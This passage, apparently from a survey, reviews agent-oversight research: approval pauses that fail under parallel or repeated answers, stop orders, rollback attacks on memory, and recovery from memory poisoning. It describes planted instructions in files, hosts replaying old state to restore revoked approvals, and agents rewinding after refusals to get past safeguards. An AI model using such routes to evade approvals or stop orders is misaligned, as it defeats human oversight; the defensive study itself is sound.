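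When an agent runs several actions in the same step and one branch pauses for approval, actions in the other branches still go ahead. If a person then rejects the plan, those actions have already happened. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that ran in parallel with the approval request took effect during the pause, while none of the 363 actions placed after the approval step did. Placing an action after its own approval step therefore keeps it from running during the pause.

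Khan then let four models plan the work in LangGraph, on three tasks chosen because they tended to trigger the problem. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate was 44 percent for GPT-4o, 19 percent for Llama 3.3, 9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for a DeepSeek model. On a customer-service benchmark he had not written, the two models he tested usually made their changes one at a time, and none of their 71 batches of sensitive actions had the combination he was looking for. The failure always occurs when a model plans its work that way, but the study does not show how often models do so in real use.

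### A changed answer and a shared approval

Khan's later study, *Resume Means Resume*, tests what happens when someone answers an approval request more than once. In one test, a person approves an action, returns to the same checkpoint and answers "no". LangGraph saves the second answer but acts on the first. This happened in all five LangGraph releases Khan tested and in all 80 live runs with two Claude models. In the live runs, the second answer changed the original decision, but the agent repeated the action with the old value. If the action is a payment, someone who goes back to withdraw approval could therefore cause a second payment.

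LlamaIndex Workflows handled the same situation correctly. Khan also repaired LangGraph's behaviour by hiding the old answer when a person deliberately returns to an earlier checkpoint. For this to work, the software needs some way to recognise that the return is deliberate. A second "yes" could be an accidental repeat of the first, which the framework should ignore, or a request for a new branch, which it should carry out. Khan proves that no program can always handle both cases correctly unless the message contains something to tell them apart.

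In LangGraph, a second answer that arrived after the run had finished had no effect. But when several processes answered the same pending request at about the same time, almost all of them carried out the action. With 16 processes, one approval produced 16 actions in every trial. Across 400 trials with between two and 16 processes, the action was carried out 2,628 times instead of 400.

LangGraph does not record the approval as used until the approved step finishes, so it accepts every answer that arrives before then. If the step is slow, for example because it waits for a model's reply, LangGraph accepts answers for longer.

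Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before the step begins. The software then lets one process carry out the action and refuses the others. An earlier version made the claim when LangGraph saved the answer, but by then the process that lost the claim had already acted. The working version is optional because inspecting a paused run also claims its approval, unless the caller marks the request as an inspection.

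### Keeping a stop order in force

For stop orders, Khan built SoundGate, a separate program that every action must pass through. It keeps lists of completed actions, rejected actions and cancelled runs, and it blocks any action from a thread left over after a cancellation. SoundGate let no action take effect during a pause in any of the 1,200 runs with live models, and it added about a millisecond to each action. It saves its decisions to disk before reporting them, and when Khan killed and restarted it, it still refused repeated actions and actions from cancelled runs. But it can't control a tool that a developer forgets to connect to it, unless the operating system blocks the tool from acting by any other route.

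SoundGate attaches each stop and each rejection to a run. If a restore starts a new run with a new identifier, the old stop order does not apply to it. To prevent this, the agent's software has to keep the identifier or attach the order to the task. The tests did not cover replacing SoundGate's log with an older copy. An older log is complete and readable, so SoundGate would probably accept it and lose every stop order issued after that copy was made.

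Stopping several agents is harder because some shared protocols only pass on a request to stop. *Airlock* (2026), a design for containing harm in multi-agent systems, compares the controls in current frameworks and protocols. In A2A, a protocol agents use to communicate, an operator can cancel one task at a time but has no command to cancel them all. Under the Model Context Protocol, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

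A stop order can also leave a misleading record. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested software that connects a model to its tools and found that no new tool started after a stop. But if the stop closed a pending approval request, the model received a message that falsely said someone had denied the request and told the model not to retry. If that message stays in the agent's saved history, the agent may later refuse to do something its user still wants. The paper recommends separate messages for an action that did not run, one that did not finish, and one that another agent stopped.

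## Authorised rollback as a repair

A system that rejects all old state also prevents its owner from deliberately restoring an earlier one. A faulty software release, a wrong setting or a planted instruction can become part of an agent's latest record, and the quickest remedy is often to restore the previous record. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of businesses in which 79 percent of respondents had reversed an action by an agent.

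### When the newest state is the bad one

Suppose version 5 of an agent's memory was sound, version 6 contains an instruction that an attacker planted, and version 7 builds on it. A forward-only counter at 7 accepts version 7 and rejects version 5. Burke and colleagues point out that Memoir, ROTE, Ariadne and Nimble all work this way, so none of them lets an administrator order a rollback.

An administrator could restore version 5 despite the counter by copying its contents into a new version 8. But the administrator first needs a list of old versions to find version 5 and confirm that it is the right one. If the counter protects only the current state, a host that controls the disk can roll back the list.

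Burke and colleagues call this a second-order rollback attack. The host supplies an old copy of the list, with its valid signature from that time, and an old version that matches it. Both pass the checks, so the administrator restores a version the attacker chose, perhaps one with a known security hole. The host can also bring back a version that the owner has withdrawn. If the owner removed version 3 from the list yesterday, the host can present last week's list, which still includes it.

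### A rollback recorded as a new version

REBOUND, the system that Burke and colleagues built, puts the history under the same protection as the current state. Every change passes through a reference monitor, a trusted program that checks each request against a policy. The monitor maintains three records on the ordinary disk and only ever adds to them:

- a catalogue of every version of every file or other object, with its hash
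- a register of named snapshots, which group versions that belong together
- a log of each change, including who ordered it and why.

The monitor reduces each record to a single hash and combines the three:

R = Hash(H(catalogue) ‖ H(register) ‖ H(log))

It then seals R together with the current counter value. An old copy of the list no longer matches the latest R, so the monitor rejects it.

To return from version 7 to the contents of version 5, REBOUND takes these steps:

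1. The monitor logs the request and the reason for it.
2. It checks that the request has the required approvals and that version 5 is still eligible.
3. It checks version 5 against the current R.
4. It adds version 8 to the catalogue, with the same contents as version 5 and a pointer back to it.
5. It logs the completed rollback, seals a new R with the number 8, saves it, and raises the counter to 8.

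The counter has only gone up, and the host still cannot present the original version 5 as current. Versions 6 and 7 stay in the catalogue, so an investigator can find out when the planted instruction arrived.

To withdraw a version, the monitor adds a marker called a tombstone, which makes the version ineligible for rollback. Deleting the catalogue entry instead would leave no proof that somebody had withdrawn the version on purpose. Once the tombstone is added, the owner can delete the version's contents and keep only the hash and the tombstone. This helps if a user has asked the agent to forget personal data, which an ordinary restore could bring back.

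Like Ariadne, REBOUND saves the new state before it raises the counter, so a crash can leave an unused version 8 on the disk. It uses Ariadne's remedy of raising the counter twice after a crash, from 7 to 9, so that the leftover file can never match the counter. If the disk holds several possible states after a crash, an administrator may have to choose between them. Burke and colleagues leave the rules for that choice to future work.

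### The GitLab tests and what REBOUND trusts

Burke and colleagues tested REBOUND with GitLab, a platform that automatically builds and releases software. REBOUND added less than a second to builds of a ten-line program and a 3,000-line AI program. A build of the database SQLite took about 230 seconds instead of 220, an increase of less than 5 percent. Rolling back a release took about 20 seconds, of which REBOUND accounted for less than one second.

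These delays are more acceptable for software releases than for an agent that saves its memory at every step. Updating one object took about 0.4 seconds at first and up to a second after 100 releases, compared with 30 to 40 milliseconds in Nimble. Saving one object after each of Omega's 1.67-second model requests would add 25% to 60% to that time. Burke and colleagues blame much of the delay on a software library that limits how often the monitor can seal new state.

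The tests measured time and storage, while REBOUND's security is supported by an informal argument, which assumes that the monitor runs correctly inside a TEE and that nobody can lower or reset the counter. Recent TEEs have no built-in counter, so the owner has to supply one. If an attacker could reset that counter, an old R and its matching records would pass every check.

REBOUND also cannot stop an insider from ordering a harmful rollback that the policy allows, though the insider cannot hide it. Burke and colleagues suggest requiring two of three people to approve sensitive operations, but they do not say how an owner should write the policy. The paper's review committee for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy listed this as a concern.

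For an agent, the safety of a rollback depends on the policy. If the policy lets an employee restore the morning record, REBOUND will log the request and reset the recorded spending to $0, so the agent can spend the $80 again. The owner could avoid this by storing the spending total and used approvals as separate objects, because REBOUND can restore some objects without restoring others. The owner could also withdraw each old version of the total as soon as a new one exists.

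### Restoring a whole memory

REBOUND restores whatever version its user names, but a user who wants to undo a bad memory may not know which version came before it. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets the user ask for a rollback in ordinary language, for example to when a certain fact was true. The system works with Google's agent toolkit and saves a snapshot of the agent's entire long-term memory after every change.

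ChronoMem writes a short description of each change. When a user asks for a rollback, it searches these descriptions for matching words and similar meanings, and a separate model ranks the results. ChronoMem then restores the top-ranked version and removes all later ones from the version history.

ChronoMem's weak point was choosing which version to restore. On LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations, it ranked the right version first in 20.5 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent for the next-best method. The right version was among its top five in 38.9 percent. On MemoryAgentBench, which involves frequent updates, the first-place figure is 33.4 percent in the paper's results table but 39.4 percent in its text. The requests contained no dates or version numbers, which made the task harder than it might be for a user who remembers the day. However, Su and colleagues discarded requests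 that fitted more than one version, and real users may be vaguer.

They then asked questions that the agent should answer as if the later conversations had never happened. The table shows the range of scores across three small language models:

| Method | LoCoMo | MemoryAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore later events | 1–3% | 0–1% |
| Search the unrestored memory for relevant passages | 19–29% | 31–36% |
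| Restore with ChronoMem | 31–39% | 45–55% |

Restoring the memory worked much better than telling a model to forget, although larger current models might follow that instruction more reliably. The scores are higher than the rate at which the correct version was chosen, presumably because a neighbouring version often contains the same fact. A neighbouring version is therefore good enough for answering a question, but it could still contain a planted instruction. Su and colleagues did not test recovery from poisoning.

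### Going back with notes on what failed

ChronoMem aims to make an agent behave as if later events never happened. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agent remember why it went back. It saves the agent's conversation and working files at each model call. When the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier point and write a note to itself about what went wrong. AgentRewind then restores the conversation and files from that point and adds the note, along with any from earlier rewinds.

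In one test, an agent repaired a software library, then ran a tool with the wrong setting and overwrote six files it was supposed to preserve. The agent rewound to just before it ran the tool, which restored the files and kept its repairs. It wrote a note warning against that setting and finished the task on the second attempt.

Across 82 engineering tasks, an agent using GPT-5.4 succeeded 62.2 percent of the time by continuing forward and 87.8 percent with AgentRewind. It succeeded 78 percent of the time when it started over with a record of earlier failures. Without the notes, AgentRewind's rate fell to 51.2 percent, worse than never rewinding. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the drop to lost information and a greater risk of repeating failed decisions. When they restarted 50 stuck runs, the agent completed 30 percent with AgentRewind and 8 percent without it.

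These tests involved honest mistakes, and after each failed submission the agent received feedback on the first requirement it had missed. After an attack, the agent's note might repeat the planted instruction that had misled it, bringing the instruction back into the restored conversation. Notes could also help an agent get past a safeguard, since it could rewind after each refusal and try again with a record of what had failed.

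AgentRewind does not rerun the steps before the restore point, so it does not resend payments made in them. But it cannot undo a payment made after that point, and the agent may make that payment again. It also leaves files that contain secrets unchanged, so a rewind does not restore an old password file. However, a rewind would restore a single-use token that was in the conversation at the restore point.

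### Removing only what came from a bad entry

Both systems discard good information along with bad. Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* tries to remove only the bad entry and whatever the agent derived from it. Each memory entry records which earlier entries, messages or tool results it came from. Once someone identifies the source of an attack, the system follows these links and revokes every entry derived from it. It then repeats the affected memory updates using clean inputs. If it cannot do this safely, it restores an earlier checkpoint and repeats everything that followed.

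In one example, an agent read a malicious file and saved an instruction to consult a restricted file about travel expenses. It also saved a genuine fact, a meal limit of $45 a day. The system revoked four entries and repeated two memory updates. Afterwards the agent consulted the public travel policy and still remembered the limit.

Uyar compared several repairs in a scripted simulation with eight series of tasks. The table shows the results when the memory consisted of separate entries:

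| Repair | Attack still works | Later questions about good memories answered | Model calls after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 8 |
| Erase the whole memory | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| Revoke the entries without repeating updates | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| Roll back and repeat everything since | 0% | 75% | 17 |
| Selective revocation | 0% | 75% | 9 |

The runs without a repair also made eight calls, so selective revocation appears to have added about one call and a full rollback about nine. When the agent instead kept one running summary, selective revocation always fell back to a full rollback. In a further test with a live model, Qwen2.5-14B, the attack persisted in all six runs without a repair and in none of the six with selective revocation.

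The live test covered only two series of tasks, and the agent could only search and read files. In both tests, Uyar told the system the source of the attack, which an owner would first have to find. The method also needs a complete record of where each entry came from. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) similarly states that a rollback is complete only for the descendants of a bad entry that somebody has discovered. These may include summaries, cached data and other agents that used the entry.

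### Do used approvals survive the repair?

None of these three experiments checked what happens to used approvals, spending totals or revocations, but the designs suggest an answer. Suppose that after the restore point an agent used approval A for a payment, and its user then told it not to contact a client:

| Repair | Record that approval A was used | Ban on contacting the client |
|---|---|---|
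| ChronoMem | Lost | Lost |
| AgentRewind | Lost unless the agent's note mentions it | Lost unless the agent's note mentions it |
| Selective revocation | Kept unless it descends from the bad entry | Kept unless it descends from the bad entry |

This assumes that the records exist only in the agent's own memory. Selective revocation preserves the most, but it can fail when an attack has succeeded. If a planted instruction caused the payment, the record of that payment descends from the instruction. Revoking the instruction and all its descendants would delete that record, and approval A would look unused even though the money had been sent. A repair should therefore remove the bad entry's influence on later decisions but keep the record of what the agent did.

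Ding and colleagues require that authority never silently broaden again, so a rollback may not restore an expired or revoked permission. They criticise existing research for treating rollback as a feature to add without asking whether it complies with this rule.

Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed offered any rollback. Only some of these restore an agent's memory; others compensate for a half-finished task or try to reverse an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues consider reversing outside effects the most important kind of rollback and the rarest. None of the works they coded reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. Uyar's experiment measures both, but only for a very simple agent.

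They also found no benchmark that tests whether an agent can retry an action after its permission has lapsed. Such a test could let an agent use an approval, then revoke the approval, restore the agent to an earlier state, and check whether it acts again. This would show whether a repair that removes poisoned memory also restores authority the agent had lost.

### Proofs about unaltered memory

Preventing poisoning would make such repairs less necessary. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that treats everything from websites, files and tools as untrusted. The model that chooses actions cannot read this material directly. A separate model without tools searches it and passes on references that hide the contents. A person or a checking model must confirm the exact text before the acting model can read it or use it in a sensitive action. In tests with Trojan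 Hippo, a benchmark in which planted content lies dormant until a later session, no attack succeeded when a model checked the text.

PerMIT has two theorems, which its designers also checked in Lean. Action Integrity states that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either one the user typed or one the user confirmed for that tool, at or before the call. Reasoning Integrity states that untrusted memory can influence the agent only through what the confirmation screen displays.

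Both theorems cover integrity but not freshness. They assume that stored blocks of memory never change, and last month's copy meets that assumption if all its blocks are unaltered. PerMIT's confirmations can also be reused and are not tied to a particular time or task. If a user confirmed Bob's account number for the payment tool, the agent could pay Bob twice without violating Action Integrity.

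Suppose the user confirmed Bob's account number in March and removed it in April because Bob had changed banks. If the host restored the March memory in May, along with its record of confirmations, the agent could send money to the old account. Action Integrity would still hold, because the user did confirm that number before the payment. To prevent this, PerMIT would need a separate freshness check on its memory and confirmations.
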